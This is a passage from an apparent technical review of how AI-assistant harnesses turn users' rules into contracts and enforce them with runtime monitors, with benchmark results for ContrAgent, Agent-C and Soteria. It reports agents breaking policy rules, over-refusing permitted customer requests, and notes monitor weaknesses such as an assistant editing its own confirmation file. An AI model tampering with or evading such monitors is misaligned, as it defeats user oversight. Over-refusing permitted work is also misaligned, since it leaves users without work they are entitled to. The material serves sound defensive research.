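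The verdict can be pass, fail or indeterminate. An indeterminate verdict counts as a failure for safety rules, but for quality rules it is left out of the score and reported separately. Song also distinguishes missing evidence from a negative finding. If a directory lookup for an email address times out, the harness has no evidence that the address is internal, so the contract should require it to wait or ask. The same applies when the harness cannot load the record of the user's confirmations.

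Song illustrates the method with worked examples but states that none is a controlled experiment, so the method's effect on agents' reliability is unknown. For a user's rules, its main contribution is a list of questions that a bare predicate doesn't answer, such as who owns the rule and which version is in force.

### The four rules as contract entries

The table shows each example rule as a contract entry. Italics mark choices that the user's sentence leaves open, and another developer could reasonably make them differently.

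| | Replies of at most 100 words | No email outside the company | Delete nothing until I confirm | Never sound condescending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Replies, *but not documents the user asks for* | *Every tool that can send email* | *Every tool that can delete messages or files* | *Replies and drafts* |
| **Author** | *The account holder* | *The account holder* | "I", *meaning the account holder* | *The account holder* |
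| **Expiry** | *When the author withdraws it* | *When the author withdraws it* | On confirmation, *for the listed items only* | *When the author withdraws it* |
| **Hard or soft** | *Soft* | *Hard* | *Hard* | *Soft* |
| **Test** | Word count ≤ 100, *by a specified counter* | *Every recipient is in the company directory* | *A stored confirmation covers every item in the call* | *An LLM judge applies a written description* |
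| **Assumption** | *The harness can hold a reply until it is complete* | *The directory is current* | *The harness can tell the user's messages from other text* | *The judge's standard matches the user's* |
| **Response to violation** | *Retry twice, then deliver with a note* | *Block the call and tell the user* | *Hold the call and ask* | *Retry once, then deliver* |

None of the sentences specifies what happens after a violation, and this may be the omission that affects the user most. After two failed retries, the harness can deliver an overlong reply, cut it off at word 100 or deliver nothing. Many users would prefer a 104-word reply to none, which makes the limit soft in practice. Even the word "never" doesn't settle whether a constraint is hard, since someone who writes "never sound condescending" is unlikely to want replies withheld whenever a judge flags their tone.

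When several people share an assistant, it can be unclear whose constraint it is. In a group chat, "until I confirm" could refer to the person who set the rule, the owner of the files or any administrator. The wording alone doesn't settle this, but the harness can usually identify the account that sent the message and record it with the rule.

The test for condescension is the weakest entry. In Bhardwaj's format, a developer could write it as a tone score of at least 0.7, which looks as exact as a word count, but the evaluator only compares the score with the threshold. A separate classifier has to produce the score, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that the framework does not supply one. The evaluator found every violation in a 200-scenario benchmark, but that result is limited by the same gap because each scenario came with the relevant facts already filled in.

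Song observes that a coding assistant working from a prose specification supplies its own default for each gap, and that nobody reviews the defaults until one fails. An assistant that stores a user's rule fills the gaps in it the same way. Asking the user seven questions about a word limit would be tiresome, but for rules about email and deletion, the harness could show the user the completed entry once and ask for corrections.

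### Revising and revoking a rule

In Bhardwaj's definition, the developer writes a fixed set of rules before deployment, and these are checked from step 0 to step *T*. But users add and withdraw rules during a session. The definition can handle this if *C*_hard(*t*) and *C*_soft(*t*) count only the rules in *A*ₜ, the set active at turn *t*. The contract must then also specify how *A*ₜ may change.

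Song's numbering scheme gives every rule a permanent identifier. A retired rule keeps its identifier, and its replacement gets a new one. Suppose rule R7 limits replies to 100 words from turn 4, and the user raises the limit to 200 at turn 19. The harness closes R7 and opens R8. A 150-word reply at turn 10 stays in the log as a violation of R7, while a reply of the same length at turn 25 complies with R8. If the harness had overwritten the number in R7 instead, a later audit would wrongly find that the turn 10 reply complied.

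Only some parties should be able to make such a change. In Song's scheme, the contract's owner approves changes to the intended behavior. Neither the agent's conclusions nor stored user preferences may overwrite an authoritative rule. A component that tries to improve the agent may propose changes, but it may not alter the criteria used to score it. For a personal assistant, this means the model can suggest relaxing the email rule but cannot edit the stored entry.

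*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds cryptographic signatures. Its rules are versioned documents signed by the owner, and any change requires a new signed version. A chat user won't sign each message, but a harness can provide some of the same protection by accepting rule changes only from the user, as with pinned rules.

The harness could immediately apply changes that tighten a rule, such as "stop emailing the sales team", but ask before acting on a remark that seems to loosen one, such as by permitting outside email. Tightening a rule by mistake inconveniences the user, who can object, while loosening one by mistake may let the assistant send an email that can't be recalled.

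### Whose rule takes priority?

Besides the user, the company that trains the model and the operator (the business that builds a product on it) usually set rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. A user's standing rule therefore ranks below the operator's instructions but above guideline-level defaults.

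The ranking matters only when rules conflict, and most of the time they don't. If the operator forbids email to competitors and the user forbids all outside email, the harness can enforce both. Prohibitions on actions can't conflict with each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Conflict arises when one rule requires what another forbids. For example, an operator might require its shopping assistant to email every customer a receipt, while a user who places orders for the office has banned outside email. The operator's rule wins because it ranks higher. The ranking doesn't determine whether the user is told, and a user who isn't told will keep relying on a rule that no longer holds.

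Models are unreliable at applying such rankings themselves. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 853 tasks in which instructions carry priority numbers and the prompt explains which number wins. In the 427 coding tasks, the model receives 12 style instructions, such as conflicting demands for tabs and spaces, with up to 12 priority levels, and must write a working program that follows the six that win. The other 426 tasks come from the prompts of 46 real agents and have up to seven levels.

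No model reached 50 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored about 40 percent. Accuracy fell as the number of levels grew. Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also dropped by more than 8 percent when only the format of the priority labels changed, which should have made no difference.

One missed instruction fails the whole task. The tasks based on real agents average 12.8 winning instructions, so a model that followed each one 93 percent of the time, independently, would pass only about 40 percent of these tasks. The result therefore doesn't mean that models resolve most conflicts incorrectly. A typical user also faces three or four levels, not twelve.

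The benchmark determines which instructions win with a few lines of code that compare priority numbers. A harness could do the same and leave the losing instructions out of the prompt, so that the model never has to rank them. But the harness would first have to find the conflicts, which Zhang and colleagues already knew because they had built them in.

### Finding rules that cannot all hold

A constraint solver can check whether rules written in logical form are compatible. The developer writes each rule as a formula over shared variables, and the solver searches for values that make all the formulas true. If it finds them, it returns them as an example. If none exist, many solvers can return a small group of rules that contradict one another. For example, if *w* is the number of words in a reply and the rules are *w* ≤ 10 and *w* ≥ 500, the solver reports that no value of *w* satisfies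 both.

The receipt example is less direct. It has three formulas:

- If the assistant places an order, it sends a receipt.
- If it sends a receipt, it emails an outside address.
- It emails no outside address.

The solver finds no contradiction, because all three formulas are true if the assistant never places an order. Once the user asks for an order and the harness adds "the assistant places an order" as a fourth formula, the four can't all be true. The harness therefore has to check the rules when the user states them and again when a new task arrives, preferably before it starts anything irreversible.

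Rules about the order of events need a different representation. Xiao and colleagues compile each one into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace and accepts it if it obeys the rule. Rules conflict if no trace satisfies all their automata. Here, too, rules can pass the check only because an assistant could obey them by doing nothing. Suppose a user says "Delete nothing until I confirm" and "Don't contact me until the spam is gone". An assistant that never deletes anything obeys both, but if the user confirms only when asked, the spam will never go away. The solver can detect this deadlock only if someone adds the goal that the spam is eventually gone.

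To find out whether a user's rule can work, a developer should ask the solver whether the assumption *A* and the guarantee *G* can hold together. This is a stricter test than consistency as Xiao and colleagues define it, which requires only that *G* ∪ not-*A* contain at least one behavior. A contract with an impossible guarantee is still consistent under that definition whenever its assumption can fail, because the component doesn't have to meet the guarantee in that case.

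Bhardwaj's test for combining two agents, by contrast, is too strict. It requires that neither agent's policies forbid an action that the other's allow. An operator who allows all email and a user who forbids outside email would fail this test, even though an assistant could satisfy both by sending only internal email.

The instructions "never sound condescending" and "explain every step as if I were a beginner" may well conflict for an expert, but a solver can't detect this because no formula captures either instruction. When rules can be written as formulas, the solver checks only the formulas, so a mistranslated rule can hide a real conflict or create a false one.

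When two conflicting rules come from the same user, the model can't use rank to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues tell the model to follow the later instruction. That is sensible when a user who set a ten-word limit asks for a 500-word essay, but the user probably wants one exception rather than a new limit, so the old limit should apply again from the next reply. If a later request to email a client conflicts with an earlier rule, the harness should ask whether the user wants to make an exception, change the rule or keep it, because a sent email can't be taken back.

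## Which constraints can a runtime monitor enforce in principle?

A contract settles what a user's rule means. A runtime monitor then has to apply the rule during a session, using only the events so far. Those events are enough for some rules but not for others, however good the monitor is. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory between 1985 and 2009. The theory applies to AI assistants because it assumes nothing about how the monitored program chooses its actions.

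### Safety and liveness

In this theory, a rule corresponds to a set of traces, namely those that obey it. The standard definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. A rule *P* is a safety property if every trace that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the damage. If σ is a trace and σᵢ is its first *i* events, then:

if σ ∉ *P*, there is an *i* such that σᵢβ ∉ *P* for every continuation β

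The ban on outside email fits this definition. Once a message has gone to an outside address, the trace breaks the rule whatever follows.

A rule is a liveness property if no unfinished trace has broken it for good:

for every finite trace α, there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ *P*

For example, an assistant that has ignored the request "Send me a summary of my inbox at some point" for 200 turns can still comply at turn 201.

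Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. One of their examples is "*A* until *B*", which they define to mean that only events of type *A* occur before *B* (safety) and that *B* eventually happens (liveness). The instruction "Delete nothing until I confirm" is purely a safety property, because the user hasn't promised to confirm and an assistant that waits forever has still obeyed. If a developer translates the instruction with the standard "until", the monitor will report an unmet requirement whenever the user never answers.

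### Monitors that can only stop a run

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and can only halt the program before a forbidden one. His argument has three parts:

1. The monitor has only the current run, so the rule must classify each run without reference to any other.
2. The monitor doesn't know the future, and the run may end at any moment. If the trace so far breaks the rule, the monitor can't let it continue in the hope that a later event will repair it.
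3. If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

Any rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Schneider's example is a seller who must serve each customer who has paid. After payment, the monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than serving the customer, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

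A monitor can't enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for access" is a safety property because once someone has waited too long, the violation can't be undone. But a monitor can't stop time, so it can only record the failure. If the limit is 60 steps of the program instead, the monitor can halt the program before step 61. Similarly, a monitor can enforce a deadline for an assistant if it is counted in actions rather than minutes.

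Schneider also shows that several monitors of this kind can run side by side and enforce all of their rules. A harness can therefore add a monitor when the user states a new prohibition, without rebuilding the others. A monitor for a stricter rule also enforces every weaker rule that follows from it, but it also blocks some acceptable runs and, in the extreme case, all of them.

When a model makes a bad request, the harness usually refuses the tool call and tells the model why instead of ending the session. Schneider considered this variant and concluded that letting a monitor refuse actions as well as end the session doesn't enlarge the set of rules it can enforce.

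### Monitors that can hold back or add actions

A harness can insert actions as well as refuse them. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert their own. It requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that the resulting run always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that the monitor does not change the effect of a run that already obeys the rule. A harness that blocks every tool call is sound for any prohibition on tool calls but is not transparent.

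Suppose a user says, "Never archive an invoice without also entering it in the ledger." When the assistant archives an invoice first, the trace breaks the rule until the ledger entry follows, so a monitor that can only halt would have to stop it immediately. A monitor that can suppress and insert has another option:

1. It holds the archive request and tells the model that the request succeeded.
2. It waits for the ledger entry.
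3. When the entry arrives, it carries out both actions.

If the entry never arrives, the monitor never archives the invoice, so no violation occurs in the outside world. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for what they call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can safely release what it has held. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties. It excludes some properties that involve overlapping obligations, such as "close every file you open", because a program could always open a new file before closing the last one. This exclusion matters little for an assistant whose sessions end, because every property is a renewal property when all runs are finite.

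In practice, the monitor can't always carry out the first step, which is to pretend an action has happened while holding it back. It can't pretend to send an email and wait for the reply, because no one can reply to an email it hasn't sent. It also can't insert an action for which it lacks the credentials. Holding actions back works for a ledger entry, because the harness can predict the result, but not for most dealings with other people.

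### Rules in temporal logic

A developer has to write the rule in a form that the monitor can process. Many monitors use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for the order of events to "and", "or" and "not". De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* examines the version for traces (sequences of events) that end. In this version, the four main operators have the following meanings at a given event.

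| Formula | True at an event if |
|---|---|
| next *p* | there is a following event, and *p* is true there |
| eventually *p* | *p* is true at this event or a later one |
| always *p* | *p* is true at this event and all later ones |
| *p* until *q* | *q* is true at this event or a later one, and *p* is true at every event before that, starting with this one |

The email rule becomes "always (email → internal)", where the arrow means "if … then" and "internal" is true when every recipient belongs to the company.

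Formulas can change meaning when traces are finite. On an infinite trace, "always eventually *p*" means that *p* happens again and again. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that *p* is true at the last event. If a developer translated "keep checking in with me" this way, a single check-in at the end would satisfy the formula.

The deletion rule needs the operator "release", which, unlike "until", does not require that the user eventually confirm. The formula "confirm release not delete" is true if every deletion comes after an event in which the user confirmed. It is also true if the user never confirms and the assistant never deletes anything.

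### From a formula to an automaton with verdicts

A program can translate such a formula into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads events. Each state represents what the formula still requires. The automaton for "confirm release not delete" has three states. It starts in Waiting, where the whole requirement remains, and ordinary events leave it there. From there, a confirmation moves it to Released, where nothing more is required, and a deletion moves it to Broken, where no later event can satisfy the formula. The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but users' rules are usually short.

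The monitor also has to report something useful before the trace is complete. "True" and "false" are too coarse for this, because a rule that holds now may fail later. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, therefore proposed four verdicts, which De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, define for traces that end:

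- Permanently true: the trace obeys the rule, and so does every continuation.
- Currently true: the trace obeys the rule, but some continuation breaks it.
- Currently false: the trace breaks the rule, but some continuation obeys it.
- Permanently false: the trace breaks the rule, and so does every continuation.

De Giacomo and colleagues show that one automaton is enough to produce all four labels. The program labels each of the automaton's states in advance by checking whether a trace ending there would obey the rule, and whether a state with the opposite answer is reachable from it. During the session, the monitor only has to follow the events and look up the current state's label.

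The table applies this to the deletion rule. The middle column uses the formula above, where one confirmation permanently lifts the ban. The last column uses the narrower reading from the contract table, where a confirmation covers only the listed messages. The formula for this reading is "always (delete → approved)", and its automaton has two states, Intact and Broken.

| Event | One yes lifts the ban | A yes covers only the listed messages |
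|---|---|---|
| Start | Waiting, currently true | Intact, currently true |
| 1. The assistant lists the inbox | Waiting, currently true | Intact, currently true |
| 2. It proposes deleting messages 1 to 40 | Waiting, currently true | Intact, currently true |
| 3. The user writes "Keep going" | Waiting, currently true | Intact, currently true |
| 4. The user writes "Yes, delete those 40" | Released, permanently true | Intact, currently true |
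| 5. The assistant deletes messages 1 to 40 | Released, permanently true | Intact, currently true |
| 6. The assistant requests the deletion of message 41 | Released, permanently true | Broken, permanently false |

If the assistant had requested a deletion right after "Keep going", both automata would have moved to Broken. Their results differ at event 6. Under the first formula, the monitor could have stopped after event 4, and message 41 is lost.

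The second automaton can be this small because the list of approved messages is stored elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues use this arrangement in ContrAgent, where ordinary code checks a predicate such as "approved" against the stored record and passes only the answer to the automaton. Their monitor rejects a call that would lead to Broken and leaves it out of the trace, so message 41 stays in the inbox and the session continues in the Intact state. This makes the rule an invariant, like the email rule.

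The table has no "currently false" verdict because a violation of a safety property is always irreparable. If a rule's automaton has a reachable state with that label, the rule isn't a pure safety property, and blocking bad actions won't be enough to enforce it.

### "Confirm after every refund"

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an assistant to send the customer a confirmation after every refund. Written as a formula, this instruction is "always (refund → eventually confirm)".

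| Event | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Start | Currently true |
| 1. The assistant refunds order A | Currently false |
| 2. It looks up order B | Currently false |
| 3. It confirms the refund for order A | Currently true |
| 4. It refunds order B | Currently false |
| 5. It answers an unrelated question | Currently false |

The verdict can alternate like this for as long as the session lasts, but it never becomes permanent. The missing confirmation might be the next action, so no unfinished trace refutes the rule. A monitor that blocks only permanent violations would therefore never block anything, even if the assistant never sent a confirmation. (The formula also has a gap, because one confirmation after two refunds satisfies it. To close the gap, the developer would need a separate formula for each order.)

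A deadline gives the monitor something to block. Xiao and colleagues use the formula "always (refund → next confirm)". After a refund, the harness prompts the agent for the confirmation and rejects any other action. In the example, it would have blocked the lookup of order B at event 2. A looser version could allow five actions before the confirmation is due. Either way, the model may stop, like Schneider's seller, and leave the customer without a message. A deadline of five minutes would be weaker still, because there may be no tool call to block when it passes.

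The other remedy is a check at the end of the session. ContrAgent lists all obligations still pending and prompts the agent to fulfill them. Any that remain count as failures. The check requires the session to have a definite end, which many chats lack because the user just closes the window. A developer could instead run the check at the end of each turn, before the harness delivers the reply.

The harness could also send the confirmation itself, from a template, as soon as the payment service reports success. Ligatti and colleagues call this insertion, and the confirmation would no longer depend on the model. Holding back the refund until the model has written the confirmation would work less well, since the model might need a transaction number that doesn't exist yet, and the payment might fail after the confirmation is written.

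Pending obligations can also conflict with prohibitions. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a booking system with two rules: a customer who pays must eventually get a ticket, and no customer may both get a ticket and cancel. If a customer pays, accepts the terms and then cancels, the first rule is currently false and the second is currently true, so separate monitors report no permanent violation. But the rules can no longer both be satisfied, because issuing the ticket would break the second. A single automaton for the combined rules detects this at the cancellation, early enough for the harness to refuse it. Separate monitors are therefore adequate for a set of prohibitions, but if some rules require actions, the harness should also monitor all the rules together.

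### Rules that compare different runs

A monitor that sees only a single run cannot enforce some rules. Suppose a company tells its recruiting assistant to treat every applicant alike, and the assistant handles each applicant in a separate session. It invites one to an interview and rejects another with the same qualifications. Inviting and rejecting applicants are both part of its job, so neither trace shows a violation on its own. A monitor would have to compare the two traces to detect it.

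Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, provide the general theory. An ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by all the traces it can produce. If *T* is the set of traces that the recruiting assistant can produce, the rule is roughly:

for all *t* and *t*′ in *T*, if the applicants in *t* and *t*′ have the same qualifications, they get the same decision

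Whether a rule is a property or a hyperproperty can depend on whether it applies to each run separately or to all runs together. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, "the mean response time in each run is under one second" is an ordinary property, but "the mean response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty. Similarly, if the recruiting assistant handled all applicants in one session, a monitor could compare them within the trace. A harness that keeps records across sessions can do some of this by flagging the second decision when it differs from the first.

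A monitor can't use records to check a constraint that depends on what the assistant would have done in a run that never took place. For example, a user might say, "Don't let what I told you about my health affect your travel suggestions." Checking this would require knowing what the assistant would have suggested without the health information. The harness could query the model again with that information removed, but a model's answers vary from run to run anyway, so a difference would prove little.

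A developer can sometimes enforce a stricter rule about single runs instead. If the harness removes the health information from every prompt that asks for travel suggestions, and nothing else in the prompt depends on that information, it can't affect the suggestions. But the assistant then can't warn a user with a heart condition about a trek at high altitude.

### What every guarantee assumes

These results are theorems about events, and they protect a user only if the events in the trace match what actually happens. This requires every relevant action to pass through the monitor. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The automaton has only two states, but there may be many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside the system, and the developer has to identify them all. For the deletion rule, the developer has to identify every command that can delete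 a file.

The harness also has to compute each predicate correctly. If it wrongly classifies "Keep going" as a confirmation, the automaton moves to Released as designed, and the assistant deletes messages without permission. No exact test exists for the predicate in "Never sound condescending".

Finally, a monitor has to block an action before it takes effect. Monitors for agents therefore check a tool call when the model proposes it, as ContrAgent does. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does the same for rules such as "authenticate before accessing data". Rules about a tool's result are harder to enforce, because the result doesn't exist until the tool has run. Xiao and colleagues note that a harness can hide a forbidden result from the model but can't undo what the tool did to produce it.

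Even a correct monitor can report a violation late. To save computation, ContrAgent tracks the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied instead of building the whole automaton. It simplifies this remainder after each event and reports a permanent violation when the remainder becomes "false". Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen after a violation has already become inevitable. For example, if one clause requires a confirmation right after a refund and another forbids that confirmation, the refund makes a violation inevitable, but the monitor may not report it until the next action, after the money has been sent.

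The assistant must also be unable to tamper with the monitor, a condition Schneider calls isolation. If the harness keeps the user's confirmations in a file the assistant can edit, the assistant can approve its own deletions, and the monitor will allow them.

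## How well do monitors of an agent's actions work in tests?

In experiments, monitors stop nearly every violation that their rules describe, often with little loss of useful work. But researchers wrote most of those rules in advance, usually from the benchmark's own policy document. It is much less clear how well a monitor would enforce a rule that a user mentions partway through a chat.

### From a written policy to a blocked refund

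ContrAgent, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026, can start from a policy in ordinary language and prepares it in four steps:

1. A language model translates each requirement into a temporal-logic formula, with placeholders where the conditions belong.
2. Ordinary code fills each placeholder with a predicate from a fixed list. These predicates test, for example, whether the agent is calling a certain tool, how often it has called it, or whether a number in the request is within a limit.
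3. The system translates each formula back into ordinary language so that a person can review it.
4. The system turns the formulas into checkers and looks for rules that conflict.

In the paper's example, the agent needs an approval before it can issue a refund, and no refund may exceed $42. Suppose the approval has arrived and the agent requests a refund of $50. Before the refund tool runs, ContrAgent detects that the amount is over the limit. Nothing that happens later could correct this violation, so ContrAgent rejects the call.

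The contract determines whether ContrAgent blocks the call, which is the default, redirects it to a safe alternative, or escalates it to a person. The model receives a message that identifies the contract, explains the problem and, where possible, suggests another action. For example, an agent that tries to issue a refund too early might get a message that it has to call the policy check first. The checkers don't use the agent's model to reach a verdict, so they work with any model that uses the same tools.

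### Blocking forbidden tasks and allowing the rest

A monitor that rejects every call never lets a violation through, so a fair test has to include permitted tasks as well as forbidden ones. SOPBench includes both, in customer-service tasks from seven fields, including banking, healthcare and hotels. Each task's label shows whether the written procedure permits the customer's request. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks per field with Gemini 2.5 Flash and averaged three trials.

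| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Added time per task (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% | none |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model as guard | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Without a policy, the agent did most of what customers asked, whether or not the procedure allowed it. With the policy in its prompt, it refused most forbidden requests but also many legitimate ones. The second model, which judged each call against the policy, blocked most of the legitimate work. ContrAgent blocked as many forbidden tasks as the second model and almost never reduced the agent's success on permitted ones. The difference was largest in the hotel tasks, where the agent completed 30 percent of permitted requests with the policy in its prompt and all of them with ContrAgent.

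ContrAgent's largest drop in success rate was in healthcare, from 90 to 83 percent, because the agent did not try again after a block. Checking a call took about 0.1 milliseconds, so most of the added 0.135-second delay presumably came from extra model calls after a block.

When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, putting the policy in the prompt stopped only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, down from 94 percent. ContrAgent still stopped 98 percent, but its success on permitted tasks fell from 90 to 68 percent, because a monitor can't make a weak model better at the tasks.

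The number of rules greatly affected the results. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of permitted tasks completed, then the percentage of forbidden tasks blocked.

| Rules that apply to the task | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Second model as guard | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 93 / 79 | 87 / 100 | 68 / 100 | 78 / 100 |
| 3–4 | 82 / 44 | 62 / 98 | 26 / 98 | 77 / 100 |
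| 5–6 | 84 / 29 | 73 / 83 | 12 / 100 | 86 / 100 |
| 7–9 | 90 / 10 | 48 / 90 | 12 / 100 | 83 / 92 |
| 10 or more | 100 / 0 | 18 / 84 | 6 / 96 | 100 / 100 |

With ten or more rules, an agent with the policy in its prompt refused most permitted requests, while ContrAgent blocked none of them. With only one or two rules, the prompt did at least as well as the monitor. The prompt stopped every forbidden task, and the agent completed 87 percent of permitted tasks with it, compared with 78 percent with the monitor. Each figure is based on about 28 tasks on average, so the gap may be only two or three tasks. Still, many users set only one or two rules, and this test provides no evidence that a monitor would have served them better than a clear prompt.

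ContrAgent adds nothing to the prompt, so the agent apparently learned of a rule only when the monitor stopped it. Xiao and colleagues did not report results for an agent that had both a monitor and the policy in its prompt, which is the setup in a harness that keeps rules in the prompt and also checks actions against them.

Both Gemini models date from 2025. The monitor's verdicts don't depend on the model, but a current assistant might follow a policy in its prompt far better than these models did, which would shrink ContrAgent's advantage. Two of the paper's three authors also work for Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of.

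### Successful tasks that broke the rules

Many benchmarks would not detect a broken rule if the task ended well. τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, scores an agent by the final state of the company's database. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded runs of four 2025 models against 37 rules from the benchmark's policies, leaving out rules that a program couldn't check from the tool calls.

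Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the right final state in all four attempts on 60 percent of the shop's tasks, 36 percent of the airline's and 25 percent of the telecom company's. But there was no task on which all four attempts also followed the rules. Most of these failures came from breaking one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97 to 99 percent of its successful runs. When Xiao and colleagues left that rule out of the scoring, the share of tasks with both the right result and the right procedure in all four attempts rose from zero to 59 percent for the shop, 26 percent for the airline and 19 percent for the telecom company.

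Few customers would mind a message and a tool call in the same turn, but other violations were more serious. In 46 percent of its successful telecom runs, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage. A test that scores only the result would also miss violations of "Delete nothing until I confirm", because the right messages would be gone at the end whether or not the assistant had asked.

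### Checking a tool call during generation

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, catches a bad tool call while the model is still generating its output. One of its rules requires an agent to look up a customer's ID before it reads an order, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C handles each tool call as follows:

1. It forces the model's output into the format of a tool call, with the tool's name first and then one argument at a time.
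2. It checks that each argument has the right type, such as a number or text. If not, it deletes the argument and has the model generate another.
3. When the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the trace and asks a constraint solver whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy all the rules.
4. If none could, Agent-C deletes the whole call and has the model generate a different one.
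5. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the prompt, and the agent carries on from there.

The rules therefore apply only once the call is complete. Unlike with an ordinary monitor, the model can then resume from just before the call without processing its whole prompt again. Resuming requires the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, which companies with closed models don't fully reveal. For those models, Agent-C has to request the whole call again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods with Qwen3 8B on a shop's customer-service tasks. The model completed 42.1 percent of the tasks when it resumed and 36.5 percent when Agent-C requested the call again. Resuming also used fewer tokens.

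The main test used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. There were no violations with Agent-C, so the table has no column for them.

| Model and tasks | Runs without a violation, no guard | Tasks completed without a violation, no guard | Tasks completed without a violation, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
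| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The last two columns count a task only if the agent broke no rule. An unguarded agent gets no credit for reaching the right result by a forbidden method, so a guard can raise this score just by steering the agent to a permitted one. Even so, the two strongest models each gain less than five points.

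The benefit was larger when the customer was trying to cheat. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 such tasks for each setting. In one, a customer insists on a refund to an account other than the one used to pay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29 percent of the shop tasks without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

The protection costs time. With Qwen3 32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without a guard.

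### Verifying a plan before acting

A monitor that judges one tool call at a time may step in only after the agent has started on a course it can't finish. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent first write its plan as a small program that lists the steps, the tool calls and the condition for each branch. The program verifier Dafny then tries to prove that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

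In the paper's example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The policy requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. The model's plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. The verifier finds that this plan could cancel without making the required check and rejects it before any tool runs. The model then gets the error and revises the plan, up to eight times. If no version passes every check, the agent proceeds with the one that passed the most.

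The agent may depart from its plan, so a runtime monitor also checks every call. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent what to do instead. The monitor provides most of the protection. In airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 74 percent of runs with unverified plans had no violations. Verifying the plans raised that to 80 percent, and adding the monitor raised it to 100 percent.

He and colleagues tested four models on the shop and airline tasks of τ²-bench and on 43 file and office tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four.

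| Tasks | Completed, no guard | Completed without a violation, no guard | Completed without a violation, Soteria | Cost per task, no guard | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

In the shop tasks, the unguarded agent lost only seven points to violations, so better obedience explains little of the large improvement there. The bigger problem was that the agent often gathered everything it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It made a change in only 57 percent of the tasks that required one, compared with 100 percent when it had a plan.

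Agents finished fewer Toolathlon tasks with Soteria. The Opus agent finished 30.2 percent without it, counting tasks where the agent broke a rule, and 18.6 percent with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 16.3 to 9.3 percent. Whether enforcing a rule is worth finishing fewer tasks depends on the rule. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to reread every file it writes, and a user might happily drop that rule to get more tasks done.

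Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies, so it costs more in conversations. With Opus, planning added a median of 2.7 seconds per turn and sometimes nearly 8. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and it avoided enough wasted steps to make them cheaper.

Soteria's advantage over a simpler monitor isn't always clear. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria completed an average of 50.8 percent of tasks without a violation, while AgentSpec, a monitor that does no planning, completed 48.0 percent. The confidence intervals overlap, although AgentSpec let through an average of 4.4 violations per run and Soteria let through none.

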